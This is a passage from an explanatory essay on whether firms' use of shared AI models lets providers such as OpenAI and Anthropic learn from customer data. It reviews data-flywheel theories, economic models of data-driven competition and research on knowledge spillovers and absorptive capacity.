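# Does Routing Firms' Reasoning Through Shared AI Models Concentrate Capability in the Model Providers?

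## The question, and how a provider could learn from its customers

Firms now use general AI models for a growing share of their analysis, programming and drafting. These models belong to a few providers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models and sell access to them. Customers use a model through a chat window or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to it. Both produce usage data: prompts, outputs, edits, corrections, ratings, and records of who used what and when. Some executives fear that this data drives a data flywheel, a loop in which more use yields more data, which improves the product, which attracts more use. If they are right, the leading providers will steadily increase their lead over their rivals, and perhaps over their customers, and very few companies will control advanced AI.

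The traffic is large and growing fast. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace version of ChatGPT, using OpenAI's own records. The amount of text the product generated for customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Roughly half of that growth came from existing customers using it more.

### What one correction could teach

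Suppose an analyst at a bank asks a model to draft a memo on whether to renew a loan to a chain of garden centres. The draft treats a large rise in stock over the winter as a sign of weak sales. The analyst deletes that claim and writes that garden centres always fill their warehouses before spring, and that the bank should instead check how much stock remains in June. She also moves the recommendation to the top, because the bank's credit committee likes it there.

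Some of the knowledge in her edit is much more useful to a provider than the rest. The committee's taste in layout matters to nobody outside the bank, and a model that learned it might write worse memos for everyone else. The point about seasonal stock would help any lender, though a provider could probably find it in a textbook on credit analysis. The judgement that made her stop at that sentence is harder to find. She might not have been able to state the rule before she saw the mistake. Economists call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people can apply but cannot fully write down, and a correction records one instance of it.

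The model's next draft in the same conversation will respect her edit. Whether anyone else ever benefits depends on how models work.

### Weights, and when they change

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first, the model's guesses at the next word are close to random. Training makes small adjustments to the weights over millions of sentences until the model ranks likely words highest. When a customer later sends a request, the model computes its answer from the weights it already has.

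Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes two broad stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns language and basic facts from huge amounts of text. In post-training, people judge the model's responses, and the developer adjusts it towards the ones they prefer to make it useful. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores a model's attempts at tasks and training pushes the model towards what scored well. Developers also use fine-tuning, which specialises an existing model by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

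None of this happens while the bank's analyst is working. Her software sends the earlier conversation with each new request, so her correction is part of the model's prompt. A new conversation starts without it, unless a memory feature has saved a note to insert into the prompt. Even then, the model's weights don't change. The research paper *Learning, Fast and Slow* says that supplying information in the prompt is quick and takes few resources, but typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights.

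For the correction to reach a second bank through the shared model, the provider must also have stored the exchange and have the right to use it. It must find the exchange among millions of others, most of them useless, and remove what identifies the bank and the borrower. It must then turn the edit into training material, such as a pair of rejected and accepted drafts or a rule for scoring future memos. Finally, it must train, test and release an updated model. This process is across-user learning, in which data from some customers improves the product for all of them. If the provider instead fine-tunes a private model on the bank's corrections, only the bank gains, which is within-user learning.

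Two developments affect how much the distinction between using a model and training it will protect customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that earlier improvements in capability came largely from bigger models and more data, while recent ones have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Expert corrections are most useful in post-training, so the bank's edits are more attractive to providers than they would have been a few years ago, although providers also get such material from hired trainers and generate some of it themselves. The second development is research on continual learning, which aims to build models that keep learning from experience after release. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang* points out that success would undermine safety research that assumes fixed weights. Success would also let a customer's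 correction change the model more directly.

### Three routes from use to advantage

A provider can learn from its customers by training models on their prompts, outputs and corrections. OpenAI may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out, but on business customers' data only if they opt in, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. In a 2025 announcement about its consumer terms, quoted in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*, Anthropic wrote that a developer's debugging session with a model "offers valuable signals that help improve future models". How much customers' corrections improve a model, and whose corrections a provider may use, remain in dispute.

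**Keeping deployment byproducts.** When a provider's engineers help fit a model to a bank's lending work, they and the bank's staff produce test sets, grading standards, worked examples and knowledge of how the process runs. The analyst's edit might become a test question about whether a memo on an invented borrower mistakes pre-season stock for poor sales. A few hundred such questions make a usable standard for judging credit memos, and a provider could train or test later models against it without keeping any of the bank's documents. The contract for that project determines who owns the standard.

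A provider can learn which uses are growing from activity across its platform, without reading anyone's corrections. Chatterji and colleagues sorted 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations by the sender's type of job and seniority, and classified 8.7 million of them by task. They also linked usage to financial accounts for a separate sample of 417 public companies. Software classified the messages, the data was de-identified, and no researcher read individual customers' messages for the study. They used only a random sample of the public companies to limit disclosure of commercially sensitive information about OpenAI's business, which suggests that the full data is worth protecting. If requests for credit memos tripled in a year, a provider with such records would know before most outsiders that a lending product might sell. The study does not show that OpenAI has chosen products this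 way.

Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, bases his argument on this last possibility. Tom Chavez runs a privacy-software company, so he has a commercial interest in the issue. He accepts that OpenAI's models do not learn from business use but argues that the company itself learns from it. His main example is a dispute over mathematics.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working on closely related equations using AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that Buckmaster had publicly asked whether their private Codex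 material played a part. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI stated that nobody had looked at the pair's data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from their usage had helped to improve its models, but could not rule it out. Two days later it withdrew that concession, saying in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* that it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months to have influenced the system, through training or otherwise.

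OpenAI says it began the work after hearing a rumour on September 1 that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. It launched an effort on all the open ones, encouraged also by a jump in the ability of its newest model. The group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 running at once. Chavez concludes that knowing what someone is working on is worth almost as much as the result. The episode supports him on the value of such knowledge, but it is poor evidence that providers get it from their platforms, since OpenAI describes the tip as a rumour and nothing public traces it to usage records. The episode also shows that outsiders can check very little, since even OpenAI needed two days and an internal review to settle on an answer to the question of training.

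### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

This worry has a precursor in Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which asked why markets handle knowledge badly. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth before seeing it, and once he has seen it "he has in effect acquired it without cost". The seller therefore risks giving the information away in trying to sell it. Arrow thought property rights such as patents help only in part, because staff change jobs, items of information are hard to separate from one another, and using information productively reveals some of it.

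Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued in his essay *The Reverse Information Paradox* that the buyer of AI is now the exposed party. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* dates the essay to July 12, 2026. A bank gets a good memo only by telling the model about its borrowers and how it judges them, so it gives the provider knowledge as well as money. Nadella called the prompts, tool use and corrections "exhaust", and argued that models learn from it. He also objected that providers train on public data yet restrict customers from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. He recommended that firms keep their own tests and records, train models inside their own systems, and use software that lets them switch between providers' models.

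The parallel with Arrow is looser than the title suggests. Arrow's buyer has the information as soon as he has read it. A bank's prompt passes through the provider's computers, but the provider's models do not learn from it unless the provider takes the further steps described above. Nadella's statement that models learn from exhaust is accurate for consumer chats on default settings but, on the providers' stated terms, not for business use on default settings. His stronger point is that the customer sees very little of what the seller learns. Arrow also gives less support than one might expect to the idea that leakage is bad in itself. He wrote that when knowledge costs nothing to pass on, using existing knowledge efficiently requires distributing it free. If every bank could learn about garden centres from a shared model, lending might improve, though banks would have less reason to work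 such things out themselves. The problem is greater if the provider keeps the gain.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, had made the charge more bluntly on CNBC on July 1. He said firms believe that AI vendors are "gonna get my IP", according to Star-Telegram's *Palantir CEO has a blunt verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic*. He also accused the vendors of stealing customers' "alpha", which Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* explains as a firm's business processes, its data and the connections within it.

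Both men's companies sell products that address the problem they warn about. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Microsoft offers the private cloud environment and model-switching software that Nadella recommends, and that Palantir's central pitch is that firms can use any model without exposing their know-how. But Microsoft also profits when the model providers do well. It committed $5 billion to Anthropic, which pledged to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud (Quartz, 2026). The two men could be right despite their commercial interests, but Nadella's essay gives no example of a customer's knowledge turning up in a provider's model.

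The providers reply that they do not train on business data by default. OpenAI makes that promise for its business products and its API, and adds that it does not share a customer's custom models with anyone else. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* state that it "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". These promises directly address training on customer content, but are much less explicit about grading standards that engineers write during a project, or counts of which tasks are growing. Determining how far the contracts cover these would take a close reading.

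### What must be true for the worry to be right

A provider can gain a lasting advantage over its rivals only if a series of conditions all hold. The table goes through them in order, using the bank as an example.

| Condition | In the case of the bank | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Use reveals valuable knowledge | The edit contains something about lending that public sources lack | Studies of knowledge spillovers, meaning benefits to firms that did not pay the full value of the knowledge |
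| The provider may keep it | The contract allows storage and reuse in some form | Contracts and retention rules |
| It improves the shared model | A model trained on such edits writes better memos for other banks | Training experiments with user feedback and expert corrections |
| Rivals cannot get the same knowledge elsewhere | Hiring credit analysts, buying data or distilling the model does not close the gap | Spillover studies, training experiments, records of market entry |
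| The improvement brings more use | Banks move work to the better model and leave it there | Market shares and switching |
| The gains do not flatten early | The millionth correction still teaches something new | Web search data and training experiments |

A formal economic model can show how large each effect must be for a lead to last or grow, but researchers still have to measure those effects.

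An argument that needs many conditions to hold is weaker than it seems. If each of the six conditions had a four-in-five chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time. In practice they are not independent, and some make others harder to meet. Providers receive many everyday corrections, but rivals collect the same sort from their own users, and a model may soon have learned what they can teach. Rare expert judgement is harder to replace, so firms are more likely to guard it. The conditions are less strict when the provider only watches which uses grow, because it can then benefit by making better choices about what to build and sell, even if the shared model does not improve.

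A provider can gain an advantage over its customers without gaining one over rival providers. Suppose every large provider learned credit analysis from its own banking customers at about the same pace. None would gain on the others, so market shares among providers would show nothing unusual. Yet a bank whose edge lay in judging seasonal businesses would find that competitors could now buy much the same judgement by subscription, or that a provider was selling its own lending product. The bank is worse off when several providers have this knowledge, because that lowers the price of its expertise further. The reverse can also happen. Thousands of debugging sessions might put one provider's coding model well ahead of the rest without revealing any secret the programmers' employers cared about.

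## Theory: when learning from customers becomes a lasting advantage

A provider with more customers has more to learn from, but it may still lose its lead if it runs out of things to learn, or if a rival sells at a loss long enough to catch up. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) worked out how large a head start must be to survive such a challenge. They had in mind products such as Google Maps and smart thermostats, but the reasoning applies to any product that improves with use.

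### Two firms and their learning curves

An incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers over infinitely many periods. Each firm's product has a standalone value s, the amount customers would pay for it if the firm had learned nothing from its users. Learning adds f(N) to that value, where N is the number of periods the firm has served the market. For the bank's credit memos, s would include the value of all the lending knowledge a provider's model got from textbooks and hired experts, and f(N) would be the value added by corrections like the analyst's.

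Both firms have the same costs. In each period they set prices, and every customer buys from the firm that offers more value for money. That firm moves one step along its learning curve, while the other learns nothing. Because winning a period improves a firm's product, either firm may sell below cost for a while if it expects later profits to cover the loss.

How much a firm will sacrifice depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit of profit earned next period. Hagiu and Wright show that one number captures the worth of a firm's learning. It is the discounted average of what its learning will add if it wins every period from now on:

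L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ f(N+1) + δ² f(N+2) + …]

Multiplying by (1 − δ) makes the weights add up to one, so L is in the same units as s. The entrant wins if its standalone lead over the incumbent is at least

Δ = L(incumbent) − L(entrant)

and otherwise the incumbent wins. Whichever firm wins the first period also wins all the later ones, since each win improves its product further.

### A worked example

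Suppose learning adds 1 to a product's value in each period of service, up to a total of 4. The incumbent is at 4 and the entrant is at 0. With δ = 0.9, L is 4 for the incumbent and 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ = 3.095 for the entrant. The entrant therefore needs a standalone lead of only 0.905, although its product is 4 behind on learning today.

For example, an entrant with a standalone lead of 1 starts with a product worth 3 less than the incumbent's. The incumbent will cut its price to cost to keep its customers, so the entrant must sell at 3 below cost to win them. It loses 3 in the first period, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, breaks even in the fourth, and earns 1 in every period after that. Discounted to the start, the losses come to 5.6 and the profits to 6.6, so entry is profitable. With δ = 0.5, the losses come to 4.25 and the profits to only 0.125, so the entrant would need a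 standalone lead of 3.06.

The discount factor, δ, depends on how fast a firm learns as well as how patient its investors are. If investors discount the future by 10% a year, δ = 0.9 means each learning step takes a year, and δ = 0.5 means each takes between six and seven years. A firm that learns quickly can therefore afford to take early losses to enter the market, provided that somebody will fund them.

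The table keeps the same starting positions and changes only the point at which each firm's learning stops.

| Where learning stops | Δ with δ = 0.9 | Δ with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop at 4 | 0.905 | 3.06 |
| Incumbent stops at 8, entrant at 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Both firms stop at 8 | 1.97 | 3.94 |
| Incumbent stops at 4, entrant at 8 | −1.13 | 3.00 |
| Neither firm ever stops | 4.0 | 4.0 |

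When learning is fast, the point at which each firm stops learning matters more than which firm has more data now. The incumbent's lead in data is the same in every row, but at δ = 0.9 its advantage, Δ, ranges from 4.0 to below zero. If only the entrant can keep learning up to 8, it wins even when its standalone product is up to 1.13 worse than the incumbent's. If neither firm ever stops learning, the incumbent's head start keeps its full value. When learning is slow, the current data gap matters more, and Δ is at least 3 in every row.

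A provider could have a higher stopping point than its rivals if it were better at turning corrections into training data, or if it alone served the customers whose corrections were hardest to replace. The stopping points would be similar if most corrections were the everyday kind that every provider collects. The best measurements of how soon real learning curves flatten come from web search.

Hagiu and Wright also prove that the firm that creates more total value over time wins, even if its rival has a data advantage. Customers can still do badly, because the winner has to offer them only slightly more than the loser could. As the winner learns, it raises its price by the full value that the learning adds. If the loser had been selling below cost to stay in the contest, its discounts shrink as it falls further behind, and customers end up worse off than before. They expect that the winner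 would share some of the gain with customers in a less extreme form of competition. Even so, banks that taught a provider about seasonal stock could end up paying for most of the improvement.

### Learning from everyone and learning from one customer

The example so far uses across-user learning. With within-user learning, N is the number of times the firm has served a particular customer. The condition for winning is the same, but the winner's profits are lower.

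In the example with two products of equal standalone value and δ = 0.9, across-user learning lets the incumbent charge each customer 4 above cost in every period, which is worth 40 today. No single customer is large enough to teach the entrant anything by moving, so the entrant's product is always 4 worse. With within-user learning, the bank could move to the entrant and teach it the credit committee's preferences. The entrant's product would be 4 worse at first, then 3, then 2, then 1, and after that the bank would lose nothing. These losses total about 9 in present value, so the incumbent cannot extract more than that from the bank.

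The bank's bargaining position weakens once it has chosen a provider. Before either provider has learned how the bank works, the bank can choose freely between them. After four periods with one provider, it would face the full cost of 9 if it left. Within-user learning thus creates a switching cost that grows with use, even if the contract has no exit fee.

Together, the two kinds of learning can produce a network effect, meaning that each customer gains from choosing what the others choose. Hagiu and Wright show this in a case where both products are free, both firms start with no data and customers can switch at any time. Suppose shared learning will add 2 to a product's value once everyone has used it, and personal learning will add 3 for each customer after their first use. If each customer expects the others to choose the incumbent, then with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 the entrant's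 product must be better by 1.8 to attract anyone. This is because a customer who stays with the entrant misses the shared improvement, and one who tries it and returns to the incumbent gets the personal improvement later.

If learning were only shared, a customer could use the better product today and still benefit from what the incumbent had learned from others if she returned later. Other customers' choices would not affect her if learning were only personal. The effect therefore requires both kinds of learning, and AI providers offer both. Memory features and privately fine-tuned models involve personal learning, while training on consumer chats is shared learning. Expectations about which provider will win could therefore matter even where switching looks easy, as Hagiu and Wright suspect they do between Google and Bing.

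### Why forced data sharing can hurt buyers

Giving the entrant the incumbent's data as a remedy closes the data gap at once, but an entrant that expects free data has less reason to compete for customers now.

Suppose a law requires the incumbent in the example to hand over its data after one period, again with δ = 0.9. If the two standalone products are equal, buyers gain because two fully trained products compete for them from the second period on, which is worth 36 to them today. Without the law, they would get only what the untrained entrant could offer. But if the entrant has a standalone lead of 1, buyers lose 3. The entrant would have entered immediately and sold at 3 below cost, but the law leads it to wait for the data, which lets the incumbent charge more in the meantime. Later periods are no better for buyers than they would have been without the law.

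In this example, Hagiu and Wright's formulas imply that buyers gain from sharing when the lead is below about 0.87 and lose when it is between 0.87 and 4. With within-user learning, the harmful range is wider and starts at about 0.56, because firms compete harder for each customer to begin with. The largest possible loss in the across-user example is about 3.1, much smaller than the gain of 36 when the products are equal. A regulator who did not know how good the entrant was might therefore reasonably require sharing. But the calculation leaves out the cost of sharing and any effect on how much firms invest in learning, so it is not enough to decide whether to pass such a law.

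### How a small lead can grow

Hagiu and Wright's result depends largely on prices. If both products were free, customers would compare them as they are today, and the entrant in the example would need a standalone lead of 4 instead of 0.905. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studied competition without prices and found that small leads in data can become very large leads in market share.

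The simulated firms face a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which they repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs and learn about an option only by trying it. A search engine faces this problem when choosing among ways to rank results. In the simulations, 2,000 users arrive one at a time, and each goes to the firm that served its last 100 users better on average. Each firm learns only from its own users.

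Aridor and colleagues then gave one firm a head start of 200 users. To isolate the effect of data, they let the firm keep what it had learned from those users but left them out of its reputation score. Without a head start, two identical firms would each get half the market on average. When both firms used the best learning method, the late firm got about 1% of the users who arrived after it entered. When both used a simple method that always picks whatever has worked best so far, it got about 33%. These figures are from one of three test problems, and the other two gave similar patterns. Better learning technology made the head start more valuable because the early firm learned more from the same 200 users.

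This conflicts with studies of learning in isolation, which had found that a little extra data makes little difference. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that those studies left out competition. Two hundred extra users would hardly matter if both firms went on to serve thousands. But the firm that starts slightly behind never gets thousands of users, so a limit on what there is to learn does not help it catch up.

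The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that firms cannot offer discounts to make up for a worse product, and the paper suggests that prices might prevent the spiral. The second is that every user goes to the better-rated firm, however small the difference. In a further test, both firms started at the same time, and one explored its options carefully while the other always took the option that looked best. Over 10,000 users, the careful firm got about 30% of the market when everyone followed the ratings, but 76% when a tenth of users chose at random. Those random choices were enough for the careful firm, which was the better learner, to recover from a slow start.

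AI has both kinds of competition. Business customers pay for what they use, so a weaker provider can win their business with discounts, as in Hagiu and Wright. People on free plans and businesses doing work where mistakes are expensive are closer to the users in the simulations. A bank that has to check every memo for errors, for example, may not want a worse model at any price.

### Tipping and connected markets

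*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by modeling investment. Two firms repeatedly decide how much to spend on improving quality, and user data lowers the cost of each improvement, so the firm with more users today can improve more cheaply tomorrow. From almost any initial difference in quality, the market in the model tips, meaning one firm ends up with nearly all of it and the other never recovers more than a negligible share.

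Innovation then slows at both firms. The smaller one knows the leader could match any improvement at lower cost, so it stops trying. The leader faces no threat, so it spends less on innovation too. By this test, the market for AI models had not tipped by late 2025. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, report that major generations of models often arrive within six to nine months of each other.

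Tipping in this theory depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, the follower could catch up as the leader approached it. The last row of the table for Hagiu and Wright's example reflects the same condition, since a head start there keeps its full value only if learning never stops. The two theories disagree more about whether learning from customers has a limit than about competition.

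Prüfer and Schottmüller's second result bears more directly on a provider's customers. They call two markets connected if user data from one helps to improve the product in the other. A dominant firm can enter one connected market after another, including markets that traditional firms have served without using data this way. For example, a provider that had learned from banks' credit memos could use that knowledge in its own lending product, and data from that product would improve its memos in turn. The argument holds only if entry costs are not prohibitive and the provider is allowed to reuse what it has learned. The theory also doesn't account for the possibility that banks might stop sending their memos to a company that had started to compete with them.

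Data sharing removes the cause of tipping here because it gives both firms the same costs of improvement. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that it does not weaken the leader's incentive to innovate. The net effect on welfare is ambiguous, though they think it is likely to be positive where data strongly affects costs. Hagiu and Wright are more cautious because the promise of free data makes the entrant in their model less willing to compete by cutting prices.

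### Know-how on the customer's side

In all these theories, the firm that sells the product does the learning. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) looks at AI models specifically, and its flywheel is know-how that builds up at the deployer, the company that adapts a provider's model for its own application. The deployer's staff learn how one family of models behaves, where it fails and how to test it, but the provider's model does not improve.

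The theory has two periods. In the first, the incumbent provider sets its fee and chooses how open to be, which covers everything from documentation to publishing the model's weights. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into its application. In the second, a rival provider enters and the deployer either stays or switches. Openness helps the deployer adapt the incumbent's model, but it later makes the rival's model easier to adapt too, because tools and methods built for one model often work with another.

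If the deployer reaches quality Q₁ in the first period, which in this theory also equals the amount of use, its costs in the second period are as follows:

- staying costs c Q² / [(1 + k Q₁)(1 + η₂)]
- switching costs c Q² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]

Here Q is the quality the deployer aims for, c scales the cost, η₁ is the incumbent's openness in the first period, and η₂ is the openness of whichever model the deployer uses in the second. The number k measures how much the deployer learns about the incumbent's model from each unit of use. With equal second-period fees, the deployer stays with the incumbent if k Q₁ is at least η₁, that is, if the know-how tied to the incumbent's model is worth at least as much as the public knowledge that helps with the new one.

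The incumbent's best policy changes twice as k rises. With the parameter values used in several of Xu and colleagues' figures, the incumbent chooses full openness (1.5) and a high fee when k is 0.1, because keeping the deployer would cost too much. When k is 0.2, it cuts openness to 0.33 to stop the deployer from leaving. When k is 0.25, it raises openness to 1.29 and cuts its fee from 2.5 to 0.5, because heavy early use now ties the deployer to it. A provider that charges little and is fairly open may therefore be making deployers dependent on it.

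This leads to what the paper calls an openness trap. If a law required full openness, the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer in the second period, so it would have no reason to offer a low fee in the first. With k at 0.26 and the other values unchanged, use would fall from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rise only from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second, leaving society worse off. At k = 0.25, the same law would do more good than harm. The trap can also disappear if the deployer can take its experience to another provider's model.

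This kind of lock-in doesn't require any data to reach the provider, so a contract that forbade training, or even storage, would not prevent it. The bank's engineers would still have spent a year writing instructions and tests around one model's behavior. The lock-in would help the provider keep its customers, but the provider would not learn anything about lending from it. Customers can reduce this lock-in themselves by writing tests and instructions that work with any model.

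Nobody has measured k. Xu and colleagues propose doing so by randomly assigning teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing what it costs them to adapt that model and a rival model to the same standard. The difference would show how much experience carries over to the rival model.

### A first attempt to measure the trade-off

Jamison and Yu, economists at the University of Florida, use data to study a similar trade-off, but in their account the provider does learn. Developers who build on an open model produce training recipes, data and bug reports that the model's owner can use to improve the next version. The pair studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. For each model, they scored openness from official documentation and counted the developers who built on it through Hugging Face, the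 main website for sharing models.

They conclude that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs, so owners must expect to gain later. Their direct estimate of that later gain comes from 62 pairs of successive models. Having 100 more developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average model in this part of the data had only about 24 developers, which implies a gain of roughly 0.01. The estimate also meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. A popular model may have a better successor simply because its owner has more money and talent, and the study's controls for owner and model size only partly account for this.

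The comparison of benefits with costs is even less reliable. Nobody can observe what openness costs an owner, so Jamison and Yu inferred it from how open the models were, assuming that each adopter was worth 2.5 in the units of their theory. They then estimated that value at 0.03. They tried to make the two figures agree by feeding the estimate back into the first step, but the procedure was numerically unstable. The result is compatible with a data flywheel but is not strong evidence for one.

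The study leaves out the closed models that most concern Nadella and Karp, so even a solid estimate would be weak evidence about them. Much of what developers produce around open models is public, so rivals can learn from it too. Rivals can't see how customers use a closed provider's models, so if the provider's contracts let it learn from that use, the knowledge it gains is more exclusive.

### Where AI models break the assumptions

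In Hagiu and Wright's theory, one firm serves the whole market in each period and the loser learns nothing. But AI customers often use several providers at once, a practice called multihoming. Xu and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a programming tool that combines models from several developers. If the entrant in the worked example had only a quarter of the market, it would still reach the limit of 4, but in sixteen periods instead of four. A split market therefore erodes a lead, but only if learning has a limit. Without one, a firm with three quarters of the market would keep learning three times as fast as the entrant. Market records are needed to show how readily customers switch providers or divide their work among them.

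The theories also assume that a firm can learn only from its own users, unless a law forces others to share. Distillation breaks this assumption because it lets a rival copy some of what a leading model's users taught it. If that raised the entrant in the example from 0 to 3, Δ at δ = 0.9 would fall from 0.905 to 0.1. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which showed that abilities can move between model families. But DeepSeek was copying its own model, whereas leading providers forbid customers to copy theirs. Distillation also threatens across-user advantages much more than within-user ones, because it cannot copy what a provider has learned about one customer and keeps in that customer's private model or memory. A rival that expects to copy the leader may compete less hard for customers in the meantime, just as an entrant does when it expects a law to give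 it the data.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, limit what a winner can charge. A customer can use one for roughly the cost of computing. If the best open model is worth 2 less to the bank than the leading closed one, the leader cannot charge more than 2 above that cost, even if it has beaten every closed rival. The bank can also fine-tune an open model on its own corrections and keep the benefit. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen alone, and a July 2026 benchmark report that ranked the open-weight Kimi K3 third among all models.

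This protection lasts only while somebody keeps paying to train strong models and give them away. Jamison and Yu estimate that openness attracts fewer extra developers the better a model is, and none for the best models in their data. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it did not release Muse Spark's weights when it introduced that model in April 2026. If other owners did the same, the open alternatives would stop improving while the closed models kept learning, and the leader could raise its prices as the gap grew.

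## Studies of knowledge spillovers and absorptive capacity

The theories of competition above assume that a firm learns something from every customer it serves. How much it learns depends on what knowledge reaches it and how well it can use that knowledge. Economists study both in their research on knowledge spillovers. Most of their evidence comes from laboratories, patents and engineers' careers, but it helps explain when a model provider could profit from a bank's expertise, and when the bank could profit from the provider's.

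### What a firm needs in order to learn from others

Economists after Arrow often treated knowledge as something that anyone could use almost freely once it leaked. In 1989 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm must do research of its own before it can use other people's. They called this ability absorptive capacity, and built it into an equation for the knowledge that firm i gains:

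z_i = M_i + γ_i (θ Σ M_j + T)

- M_i is the firm's own research.
- Σ M_j is the research of all the other firms in its industry.
- θ is the share of that research that leaks out, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities, government laboratories and suppliers.
- γ_i is the firm's absorptive capacity, the fraction of this outside knowledge that it can use. It also runs from 0 to 1, and it rises with the firm's own research.

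Research benefits a firm through its own discoveries and by improving its ability to learn from others. A firm with no absorptive capacity (γ = 0) gains nothing from other firms' knowledge, however much of it spills over.

A company has less reason to do research if its rivals will pick up the results, but more reason if the rivals' results leak too, because it can't use them without doing research of its own. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that leaks can increase research where learning is difficult and firms do not compete too closely. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, found a limit to this argument. In his model of two competing firms, one firm's ability to learn discourages the other from doing research, which leaves less to learn from. Both firms cut back unless the market is small or the learning effect is weak.

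Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, tested the idea on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers. They could not observe learning, so they asked whether firms spent more on research where outside knowledge was plentiful but hard to absorb. They assumed that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science because it is less tailored to the firm's needs. Firms spent more on research, as a share of sales, where research managers rated basic science as more relevant, and slightly less where managers rated applied science as more relevant. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending rose with the amount of leakage. These results fit the theory, but they do not show that the spending made firms better at learning.

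Later studies of the returns to research disagree about whether doing research builds absorptive capacity. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, list several studies that support the idea, including one of industries in thirteen OECD countries and a case study of drug companies. But *R&D/Returns Causality* reports that absorptive capacity becomes statistically insignificant once the analysis allows for lasting differences between firms. On that account, some firms do more research because they are better at it, and doing more does not improve their ability to learn from rivals. This disagreement matters for the fear that firms will lose their judgement if they rely on models for reasoning, because if research does not build absorptive capacity, giving up research should not destroy that capacity.

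### Why prior knowledge matters, and how firms get locked out

Cohen and Levinthal based their account of the firm on psychological research into memory and learning. People remember new facts by linking them to concepts they already have. In one experiment they cite, students who knew Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they already understood the programming concepts. Brief exposure to material has little effect, and the more effort people put into working through it, the better they can recall and apply it later.

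The bank's analyst could correct the memo about the garden centres because she had judged seasonal businesses before. A colleague who had only read finished memos might have missed the mistake. The bank also needs people who understand her correction and know which other loans it affects, so a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know. Much of this knowledge is tacit and concerns the firm's routines, which makes it hard to buy. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm could quickly replace it by hiring staff, using consultants or acquiring another company, and they cite research showing that new technical staff take a long time to become fully useful.

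They also described an extreme outcome they called lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up. It no longer understands the field well enough to notice new opportunities, so it sees no reason to invest. Even if it does notice them, it has to rebuild its expertise from a lower base, which costs more. Each decision not to invest can be sensible given what the firm knows at the time. A bank that cut its credit research because a model wrote good memos might save money for years before it encountered a kind of loan that the model assessed badly, and by then it might have nobody who could recognize the mistake.

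### How economists measure spillovers

Researchers can seldom watch knowledge move from one firm to another, so they look for traces. In 1986 Adam Jaffe proposed measuring how close two firms are in technology by comparing the fields in which they patent. If F_ik is the share of firm i's patents in field k, the closeness of firms i and j is

P_ij = Σ F_ik F_jk / √(Σ F_ik² × Σ F_jk²)

Economists score the similarity of two firms' patents from 0, for no field in common, to 1, for the same mix of fields. A firm with half its patents in encryption and half in payments scores 0.5 with a firm that has half in payments and half in printing. If the second firm spends $100 million on research, it adds $50 million to the pool of outside research from which the first might learn. Economists then test whether firms with larger pools do better.

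Patent citations are a more direct but still imperfect trace of knowledge spillovers. Patent lawyers and examiners sometimes cite inventions that the inventor never used, and much useful knowledge never appears in a patent.

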